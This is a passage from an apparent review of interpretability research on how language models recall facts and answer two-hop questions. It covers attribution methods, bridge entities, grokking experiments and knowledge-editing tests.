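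Direct logit attribution holds the final rescaling (LayerNorm) fixed, but the scaling factor depends on the vector's size, so removing a component changes it. If a removal shrinks the vector by 10%, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared each head's attribution in GPT-2 small with its true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and rescaling again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that removing a head changes the scaling enough to offset about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. The percentages from Pythia are therefore rough estimates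 of how much each mechanism contributes.

Another problem is that components can cancel each other out, and not only in neighbouring layers. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads, which can make attribution misleading. Negative contributions may also be a regular part of recall. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as the cities in a country, and sorted attention heads by how much they promote and suppress particular words.

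Another problem is that the split by word shows which position a head read from, but not where the information at that position came from. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that read almost only the relation but still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's tokens from drawing on the athlete's name, the head produced much the same list of sports for every athlete. Facts about the athlete had evidently moved to the word "sport" before the head read it. The same happened with some mixed heads in the smaller model. "Italy" was one such head's top token when it read the relation in the Colosseum prompt, but fell to 78th after a similar block. So the contributions from the two parts of the prompt are less independent than they appear from their labels. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to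 use more sophisticated circuits.

### Adding up routes in newer models

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) is the most direct recent test of additivity. It uses facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should lead to Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, information about the year took two main routes. It moved to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, or directly to the last position from the middle layers onwards.

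The researchers could open and close these routes by controlling which positions could attend to the year. They scored each run by the lead of the right answer over the right answer for a different year. A route's gain is the increase in this lead compared with a run in which no later position could attend to the year. If the routes are additive, then

gain with the subject route only + gain with the direct route only = gain with both routes.

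The two sides agreed to within 5% in three of the models. In the fourth, a DeepSeek model built on Llama, the sum fell 7% short, a small but statistically significant difference. When at least one route helped on a question, both helped 73% to 82% of the time. How much each route contributed again depended on the relation. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for questions about a politician's office, but only 20% to 46% for questions about an athlete's team.

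This is stronger evidence than direct attribution because it includes indirect effects. Niwa and colleagues recovered 37% to 49% of the shift between the two answers by transferring only what the last position had read from the year, but at most 1% when they also held the MLP outputs at that position fixed. Direct attribution would have assigned almost no effect to the attention heads on this route, because their signal affects the answer only after the MLP layers transform it.

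However, the test doesn't confirm the four mechanisms. Both routes carry the same information, the year, whereas subject and relation heads supply different information. The score is also narrow in the sense that Chughtai and colleagues criticise. In the example, both candidates are football clubs, so any contribution that favours all clubs equally cancels out. The two routes together accounted for only 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest passed through other positions.

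*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) offers less direct support. It identified neurons, the individual units of MLP layers, that respond to a particular relation. Switching off more of these neurons made the model get more facts wrong. We would expect this if many small contributions add up, but it doesn't show that the contributions are independent.

### Questions that a simple sum cannot answer

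Some sets of facts are impossible to recall by adding independent contributions from the subject and the relation. Suppose that Anna was born in Paris and died in London, while Ben was born in London and died in Paris. Let F be a person's contribution to the logit of "Paris" minus their contribution to "London", and let G be the same difference for the relation. To answer all four questions, the model needs

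F(Anna) + G(born) > 0 and F(Ben) + G(died) > 0,

F(Anna) + G(died) < 0 and F(Ben) + G(born) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that F(Anna) + F(Ben) + G(born) + G(died) is positive, but adding those in the second line shows that it is negative. No choice of numbers can satisfy both lines, so the subject and the relation must interact somewhere in the model.

Chughtai and colleagues' prompts mostly avoid this difficulty. They ask for an athlete's sport, league or country, and a list of all sports is enough to pick out the sport from the other facts about the athlete. Family relations are harder. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" in Llama 2 7B. The vectors at Mozart's name are identical in the two prompts, since the relation comes later, and they contain both "Maria" and "Leopold".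 The right name began to score higher than the wrong one only at the relation's tokens and the last position, after the model had extracted Mozart's attributes. Yu and colleagues conclude that deeper layers at these positions combine the attributes with the requested relation.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe one way for a model to do this. A subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes one answer. The MLP uses the relation to select which block to let through. Because the MLP is nonlinear, it can set the other blocks to zero instead of only adding to them. The researchers proved that such a model needs vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Small transformers that they trained on invented facts learned a similar solution. When they froze the MLP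 and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it retrieved a completely new set of facts, so it had learned to select an answer without storing the facts. Their experiments on full-sized language models are preliminary.

The questions about time also require interaction between person and year. Niwa and colleagues tested whether the year adds the same component to every subject's vector. A component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The two routes' contributions add up, but the subject route carries information specific to the combination of person and year.

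### Refinement or contradiction

The additive account depends on subject enrichment, because subject heads need an enriched vector to read. Chughtai and colleagues present their work as a fuller description of the circuit that Geva and colleagues had outlined, and Popovič and Färber call it a refinement. The disagreement is about attribute extraction, specifically whether the relation influences what heads take from the subject.

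In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which a subject head's attention depended on the relation in a way they could interpret, and all of them involved countries. The relation seems to have much more influence in newer models. Niwa and colleagues found that changing the relation altered which heads read the subject far more than changing the year did. They then removed what the most relation-sensitive heads copied from the end of the subject's name. This changed the model's top answer on 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads with contributions of similar size.

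Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a similar dependence in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some of its heads produce words that describe the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. These task heads look much like relation heads, one of which also ranked "cities" first on a prompt about England's capital. When the researchers amplified the task heads on prompts that the model had got wrong, more of the heads that retrieve answers produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. A head that names the type of answer can therefore affect the output indirectly, by changing what other heads retrieve. This effect violates the independence condition, and direct attribution misses it.

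The order in which information reaches the last position doesn't show whether the contributions are independent. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the vector at the last position of a prompt about Japan's language and inserted it into a prompt about France's capital. In the middle layers of four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the typical result was "French", which combines the inserted relation with the original country. In later layers, it became "Japanese". This confirms Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation takes effect first. But the result would be "French" whether the relation signal guided later heads to France's language or merely raised the scores of all languages and subject heads then added facts about France.

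The additive account is best read as a refinement of the last stage of the three-step description, which left out that recall also raises the scores of all answers of the right type. The claim that the contributions are independent has weaker support. It is a fair approximation for Pythia-2.8b on facts of clearly different types, but the experiments on newer models suggest that the relation also changes what the model extracts from the subject.

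## The view that two-hop questions are answered through the bridge entity

Contributions to a single fact can add up in any order, but a two-hop question seems to require a fixed order, because a model that works through the bridge entity must find that entity before it can look up the second fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a sequential account, illustrated with the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Early layers identify the performer as John Lennon at the word "Imagine". Middle layers carry this information to the last position, where later layers look up Lennon's spouse and produce "Yoko Ono". Researchers also call such a circuit hop-aligned, because the order of the hops matches the order of the layers.

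As in the Dallas prompt, the relation comes before the name, so the first step can happen at "Imagine". If the account is right, the bridge entity should be detectable inside the model even though the prompt never names it, and changing its representation should change the answer.

### Measuring the two hops separately

Yang and colleagues looked for each hop in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

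Their measure of bridge recall applies the logit lens at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'". If pₗ is the probability that the lens gives at layer l, then

recall(l) = log pₗ("Stevie"),

using only the first token of the name. The researchers then changed the description so that it no longer fitted Wonder, either by changing the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They counted the first hop as successful if recall was higher with the original description. Chance would produce this result half of the time.

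For the second hop, they compared the two-hop prompt with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let P and Q be the model's output probabilities for the two prompts. The consistency score is

consistency = −½ [H(P, Q) + H(Q, P)], where H(P, Q) = −Σ P(w) log Q(w)

and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The score is higher when the model completes the two prompts in a similar way, whether or not the completions are correct. Yang and colleagues moved the vector at the end of the description slightly in the direction that increased recall most steeply. If consistency rose as well, they counted the second hop as successful. Chance is again 50%. At the best layer for each test, the success rates were:

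| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song or other entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Both hops succeeded together on up to 46% of prompts in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. This adds little to the separate success rates of 71% and 64%, because the hops would succeed together about 45% of the time if they were unrelated. Results also varied widely between types of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the first hop succeeded on at least 87% of prompts in both tests and the second on at least 82%, at every model size.

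The second test is more demanding than the first because it requires later layers to use the singer's name, not just retrieve it from the description. Larger models presumably store facts about more singers, which would help only with retrieval. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement with size on the second hop may reflect a limit of the architecture or of pretraining. They also link it to the compositionality gap, which had not narrowed with size in GPT-3. But the gap did narrow with size in the later Llama 3 family, so the second hop may also improve with size in models they did not test.

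The test may also understate the second hop, because it pushes the vector towards predicting "Stevie" as the next word, and later layers may need the information in a different form. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on altered facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The model then had to combine each new fact with one it already knew, such as who leads that country. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy on these two-hop questions, and training the bridge vector to predict the entity's name gave 29%. Training it to match the vector that the model forms when it reads the name in a sentence gave 71%.

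### Where each hop takes place

Biran and colleagues studied six models released in 2023 and 2024. To reduce shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

To find the entities, they used Patchscopes with a prompt that asks for a short description of whatever the inserted vector represents. If the model's text named John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing the bridge. For the questions answered correctly, they found the bridge at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and the answer at the last position of the prompt, in these shares of cases and at these average layers:

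| Model (number of layers) | Bridge found | First layer, on average | Answer found | First layer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

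The bridge entity appeared first in every model, although the margin in Llama 3 70B was under four layers out of 80. For 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, at least one of three tests also detected information moving from the first entity to the last position, mostly in the middle layers. One of these tests was attention knockout, applied to seven layers at a time. At the last position, MLP layers promoted the final answer more often than attention layers did. This resembles the lookup at the last position that Lv and colleagues described for single facts.

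The order is less clear at the last position alone, where the answer became readable earlier on average than the bridge in three of the six models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the hop-aligned account based on similar results.

Timing also only partly explained the failures. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model got the question wrong, three layers later than when it got the question right. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on questions the models got wrong.

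### Back-patching

If the second hop fails because the bridge arrives too late, sending the information back through the earlier layers might help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching that they call back-patching:

1. They run the model on the question and save the vector at one position and a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. They run the same question again and overwrite the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, such as layer 5, with the saved one.
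3. They let the model continue from there, so layers 6 to 20 process that position again with information they had already helped to produce.

The method adds no outside knowledge and doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge entity. It repaired between 32% of failures (in Llama 2 13B) and 66% (in Pythia 6.9B), both when patching the end of the first entity. In all four Llama models, patching the last position worked slightly better than patching the first entity.

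However, these figures count a question as repaired if *any* pair of layers led to the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. Mu and Wang (2026) also point out in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* that the repair depends on choosing the best pair for each question. Some repairs may have worked because the model was already close to the right answer. Others may have repaired the first hop, since patches at the first entity worked best with vectors from the lower layers. The results show that the model was capable of answering many of the questions it failed, but not how many it failed because the second fact was missing from the later layers.

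Mu and Wang avoided the search over layers by using Ouro, a family of pretrained models that run the same stack of layers four times. They gave the models a list of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. After the first loop, the 1.4-billion-parameter model got 42% of these questions wrong and the 2.6-billion-parameter model 35%, although both could answer nearly all the single-hop versions.

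They then copied the queries, the vectors that determine which positions attention heads draw on, from the last position in the third loop into the same layers in the first. This corrected the answers to 90% and 97% of the questions that the models had got wrong after one loop and right after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours.

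In a further test, the inserted queries came from a list in which Bob had a different box. The models most often answered with the colour that the current list gave for that box (45% and 48% of cases), and gave the other list's answer in only 13% and 8% of cases. So the queries often carried information about the bridge, not just a finished answer. But the facts were in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't test whether later layers can recall facts from the model's weights. On natural questions, the repair was weaker and worked only in the larger model.

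### Why a known fact can be out of reach

The fact that Yoko Ono was John Lennon's spouse illustrates the storage explanation. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is in the prompt, so its vector passes through every layer, and early MLP layers can add information about Ono. In the question about Imagine, there may be no usable vector for Lennon until about layer 9, after layers 1 to 8 have already processed that position. Those layers don't run on it again, so if only they can get from Lennon to Ono, the model can answer the single-hop question but not the two-hop one. To answer both, it needs another copy of the fact in the later layers.

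Hochman and colleagues' results on single facts make this plausible. Llama 3.1 8B had usually finished enriching a named subject by around layer 5, whereas Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B at around layer 9. But most facts also had a second, much deeper chain of layers, so many of them may be available in later layers too.

Shi tested the timing more directly in newer models. He replaced the vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the vector that the model forms for the country's name at the same layer. This helped between layers 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and between layers 6 and 12 in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on the second hop rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the country. Replacing the vector in late layers didn't work.

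Shi also showed that the bridge vector affects the answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, replacing this vector with one for the new entity raised two-hop accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B from at most 28% to about 54%. In models he had trained to form the right bridge vector, restoring the old entity's vector cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. The second hop could evidently use the bridge vector when it was in the right form. The second fact was available but the bridge was wrong, so these failures have a different cause from the one Biran and colleagues propose.

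In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can infer that people in his city speak Japanese. They found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that learning in early layers leads to different kinds of generalisation from learning in late layers.

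But storing the facts in the right order isn't enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be about 50% if order were the only obstacle. When the researchers used fine-tuning to force the first fact of each pair into earlier layers than the second, the model still failed to combine invented facts.

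### Small models trained from scratch

Nobody knows exactly which facts a pretrained model has seen together. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training an 8-layer transformer on an invented world. The world had 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation was a single token, and a two-hop question consisted of the three tokens e1, r1 and r2.

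The training data included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. The researchers also made two-hop examples from 95% of the facts, the *combined* facts. The other 5%, the *isolated* facts, never appeared in a two-hop example. The researchers could then test the model on new pairs of either kind of fact.

With 7.2 two-hop examples for every combined fact, the model had learned the training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new pairs of combined facts was still below 10%. That accuracy became almost perfect with around 50 times as much training, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

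Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching to see what had changed. In the final model, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and stored the bridge entity at r1 by layer 5. The upper layers then combined the bridge with r2 to find the answer. The bridge was already readable at r1 before grokking, but it had little effect on the output. That effect grew sharply during grokking, which suggests that the model was learning the second hop.

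Before that, the model probably memorised each two-hop example separately. Wang and colleagues explain the switch by the number of facts that each method has to store. Memorisation requires the single facts and all the two-hop examples:

40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600.

The sequential circuit needs the single facts in the lower layers and at most one more copy in the upper layers:

2 × 40,000 = 80,000.

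Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the more efficient solution. As this explanation predicts, a stronger penalty and more two-hop examples per fact each made grokking happen sooner.

It also explains the failure on isolated facts. Nothing in training pushed the model to store a second copy of a fact that never served as a second hop. Results from a comparison task support this explanation. When the model had to compare the attributes of two entities, such as their ages, it could retrieve both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed no second copy and generalised to isolated facts.

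### Why upper layers don't learn isolated facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of invented world to separate the two hops. They tested a standard 8-layer model on every combination of facts, and later a looped model that uses the same weights for its lower and upper layers:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
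|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% |

The standard model could therefore use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had found the same pattern. They also removed particular facts from the second hop in all training examples, and the model then failed on questions that needed those facts second, though it could still use them first.

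In the standard model from Zhang and colleagues, layer 5 marked the transition between the hops. The logit lens showed the bridge at r1 by that layer, and afterwards the signal for the relation at r2 faded and the answer emerged. The researchers replaced the bridge vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, this usually led to a wrong answer. Vectors from combined facts began to give the right answer at about the same time as the model began to generalise to new pairs of combined facts. Vectors from isolated facts did so later still, when the model also began to answer questions that had an isolated fact as the first hop. So the first hop generalised once the model represented an entity in a similar way whichever fact it came from.

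Their explanation for the second hop is that training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve the answer. When the model learns "Lennon, spouse, Ono" on its own, the lower layers can already produce a vector for Ono at the word "spouse", and the upper layers only have to turn that vector into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Lennon and "spouse" separately and must retrieve Ono themselves, which they have been trained to do only for facts that were combined in training.

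Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, the model needed to attend to the entity only in the lower layers, and blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from r2 to the bridge's position in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to almost zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect.

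They also trained the upper layers to answer isolated facts from internal vectors instead of tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact, without any new two-hop examples. The result is strong evidence for their explanation, because the training added only the ability they thought was missing.

### Giving the second hop access to the facts

Looped models solve the problem more simply. Their lower and upper layers share weights, so a fact learned for the first hop is also available for the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights allowed generalisation to isolated facts. In Zhang and colleagues' looped model, the bridge vector at layer 5 came to resemble the vector that the same entity has at layer 1 when it appears as an input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model. The shared layers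 could therefore process the bridge much as if the question had named it. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that running such models for more loops also let them answer questions with more hops than any in their training data.

The survey by Pan and colleagues describes a different remedy for pretrained models, called back attention, which lets lower layers use vectors from higher layers at other positions. Yu and colleagues developed the method and found that it substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions.

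However, models with separate layers can avoid this failure. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard 8-layer design and changed only the training data. They presented each single fact both in the ordinary format and with a placeholder in front, which moved its tokens to the positions used in the second hop. In a smaller world of 200 entities, the model then learned to answer questions made from isolated facts.

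This worked only if combined facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto hypothesise that the shared format leads the model to process isolated and combined facts in the same way. They didn't establish whether this causes the model to store the isolated facts in its upper layers.

### From small models to pretrained ones

These experiments show that a standard transformer can learn the sequential method from examples, and that it can recall two facts perfectly without being able to combine them. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they can rule out that the model had already seen the answer to a test question. They can also change one condition at a time, so the evidence about causes is much stronger here than in Llama.

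These experiments can't show how often a pretrained model uses the same method. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models and when each entity had a two-token name, but their artificial world still had a fixed question format and a fixed number of relations per entity. In ordinary text, a fact may appear in thousands of different contexts, and we usually can't tell whether it appeared as a second hop in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models on natural-language questions derived from Wikidata. Accuracy with an isolated second fact was 62% to 79%, so the remedy isn't limited to artificial symbols, but this doesn't show which circuit an existing model has learned.

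The small models also make evidence from decoding harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from 92% of the relevant vectors while their model was still memorising, before it could answer new two-hop questions. Decoding the bridge entity from Llama's vectors therefore doesn't prove that Llama used it to answer.

The most important difference may be that the invented facts are random, so knowing e1 gives the model no clue to e3 except through the bridge or a memorised example. In real text, e1 and e3 often appear together, as "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" do, which makes a shortcut much easier to learn.

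## The view that many two-hop answers bypass the bridge entity

We can't tell from a correct answer to a two-hop question whether the model used the bridge entity. Some researchers argue that pretrained models skip it on many questions, and almost always on certain types. Their evidence comes from the training text, models with edited facts, and questions where decoding doesn't detect the bridge entity.

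### Three kinds of bypass

The simplest bypass is a memorised association between the first entity and the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson was born in the United States, so her name and the country often occur together, and a model could answer correctly without retrieving any year.

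A model can also guess the answer from part of the question. If the question includes "the country of", the model can guess the United States because it is a frequent answer, whoever the question is about. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered by association or guessing, and they built a new dataset to exclude both.

The third kind is a direct mapping that covers a whole class of inputs. A model might learn a single operation that maps any film to its director's birth year without representing the director. Unlike a memorised pair, such a mapping could work for films that never appeared next to the answer in training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that solves two-hop questions using what the paper classes as a shortcut pattern. A model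 that answers correctly on new combinations of facts is therefore not necessarily composing them.

Researchers can test for the first two kinds by deleting words from the questions, as Biran and colleagues did when they filtered theirs. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it was guessing. If it gave that answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", they attributed this to an association between the song and Ono. Depending on the model, these tests removed 10% to 14% of 82,020 questions. The total includes questions that the models couldn't answer, so the share among correct answers was higher. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) also found that a model could give the final answer when the text of the first hop was missing.

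The second deletion test may wrongly flag some answers as bypassing the bridge entity. "The spouse of Imagine" makes sense only if one supplies the performer, so a model could still reach the right answer by going through Lennon. Deletion can also miss a direct mapping, because the model may need the full question to determine which mapping to apply.

### Co-occurrence in the training text

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for associations in text between a question's first entity and its answer, and then for the effects of those associations on models. They used 3,000 questions from the knowledge-editing benchmark *MQuAKE* (2023), each based on a chain of two to four facts. For more than two thirds of the questions, the first entity and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and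 "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, which could help a model answer a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together, although Trump was the answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

To find out whether GPT-J used these associations, the researchers compared the neurons behind its answers. They raised the activation of each MLP neuron from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps, and measured at each step how steeply the probability p of the right answer changed:

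attribution = (w ÷ 20) × (sum of the slopes of p over the 20 steps).

A neuron counted as crucial if its attribution was above 0.2. Ju and colleagues then calculated

overlap = (crucial neurons shared by the full question and its single-hop questions) ÷ (crucial neurons for the single-hop questions).

They took low overlap as a sign of a shortcut, since a model that works through every hop should reuse the neurons for each hop. The overlap was 2.9% when the first entity and the answer co-occurred more than ten times, and 3.4% for the other questions. When the prompt made the model write out its reasoning, the figures were 3.5% and 3.6%, respectively.

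The differences go in the expected direction but are small, and the overlap was under 4% even when the model wrote out every step. A low overlap also fits the sequential account, because if the second lookup happens in later layers than it would for a single-hop question, it will involve different neurons. The sequential account doesn't explain the link with co-occurrence as easily, although entities that co-occur often are probably also better known, which could affect the neurons for other reasons.

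### Edits that leave the old answer in place

Knowledge editing offers a more direct test. In an example from Ju and colleagues, a model has learned that the next Olympic Games will be in Japan, and an editor changes the country to France. The model's answer for the continent should change from Asia to Europe if it works out the continent from the country, but stay the same if it has learned a direct association between the Games and Asia. This shortcut does no harm before the edit, because both routes lead to the same answer.

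In *MQuAKE*, GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the benchmark's multi-hop questions before editing, but only 7.6% after edits with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method. Ju and colleagues asked how many such failures were due to shortcuts. They applied three editing methods to GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and asked each question in three wordings. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model answered all the single-hop questions correctly but still gave the old answer to the full question. This happened for at least one wording in 15% to 24% of cases, and for all three in 9% to 12%. In the cases that failed in all three wordings, the first entity and the answer also co-occurred more often on average.

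They then tried to erase the shortcuts by setting the crucial neurons for the full question to zero. They did this for questions whose first entity and answer co-occurred more than ten times. The rate of old answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in Llama 2 and by 0.5 to 4 points in GPT-J. But the rate of successful edits rose by at most 3 points, and it fell in one of the six combinations of model and method. The researchers had chosen the neurons for their effect on the probability of the old answer, so removing them would tend to suppress that answer whichever route had produced it.

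Some of the unchanged answers were probably correct. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the benchmark and found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question left out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only for Mohler's religion, so an edit to his employer shouldn't change the answer.

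A more important objection concerns which fact the edit changes. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and the edit changes the second fact by making Jack Dorsey a citizen of Latvia. If the model still answers "United States", it may have used an association between Twitter and the United States, or it may have gone from Twitter to Dorsey and then found an unedited copy of his citizenship in later layers.

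These explanations predict different results when one of the two facts is edited. A shortcut uses neither fact, so the model should still give the old answer after an edit to either one. If the cause is a second copy in later layers, an edit to early layers should change the two-hop answer when it targets the first fact but not when it targets the second.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, compared the two cases in GPT-J with about 300 two-hop questions of each type. They edited layers 3 to 8 with a method called PMET. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, later varied the layer, using ROME on the same model. These are the shares of two-hop questions to which the edited model gave the new answer:

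| Experiment | Edited layers | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 3 to 8 | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| He and colleagues | 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| He and colleagues | 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| He and colleagues | 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| He and colleagues | 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| He and colleagues | six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

Early edits worked much better on the first fact than on the second, while edits at layer 20 worked better on the second. The reversal is stronger than it looks, because late edits were less reliable even on single-hop questions. When He and colleagues edited the second fact at layer 5, the model gave the new answer to 79.7% of reworded single-hop questions, compared with 28.1% at layer 20. Relative to these rates, success on two-hop questions rose from about 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. *CaKE* (2025) reports the same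 reversal between two editing methods. ROME did worse when it edited the second fact, while WISE, which acts in later layers, did worse when it edited the first. An association between the first entity and the answer can't explain why the layer of the edit matters in this way.

The high score for six simultaneous edits is less informative, because He et al. found that heavily edited models give the edited answer whether or not it fits the question. This fault would be scored as correct when the edit changes the second fact, since the edited answer is then also the right answer to the two-hop question. When the edit changes the first fact, the two answers differ, and six edits did slightly worse than one.

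Zhang, Li and colleagues also found direct signs of the bridge entity in the unedited GPT-J. At the last position, the logit lens signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge signal in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer, whereas weakening the signal for an unrelated word had no significant effect. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) attributed two-hop answers in GPT-2 Large partly to MLP layers 17 to 22, a separate group well above the early layers that editing methods usually change.

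Shortcuts may still account for part of the failures. On the full set of 3,000 questions, which includes longer chains and multiple edits, the difference between first and last facts was much smaller. With PMET, GPT-J gave the new answer to 12% of questions after edits at the start of the chain and to 7% after edits at the end. It still gave the old answer in 24% of cases after edits at the start, compared with 38% before editing. Some of these cases involve incomplete wordings or failed edits, but the rest are the best candidates for shortcuts, since an unedited second fact can't explain them. The figure of about 20% from Ju and colleagues doesn't separate these candidates from cases in which only a later fact changed.

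### Questions without a visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for direct mappings by comparing types of question. Their 18 tasks have the form g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. Nine are factual, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. The others combine opposites with translation, do arithmetic, reverse words or rotate colours. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new input. The researchers usually left out any description of the task because wording such as "the birth year of the director of" might lead the model to work in two steps.

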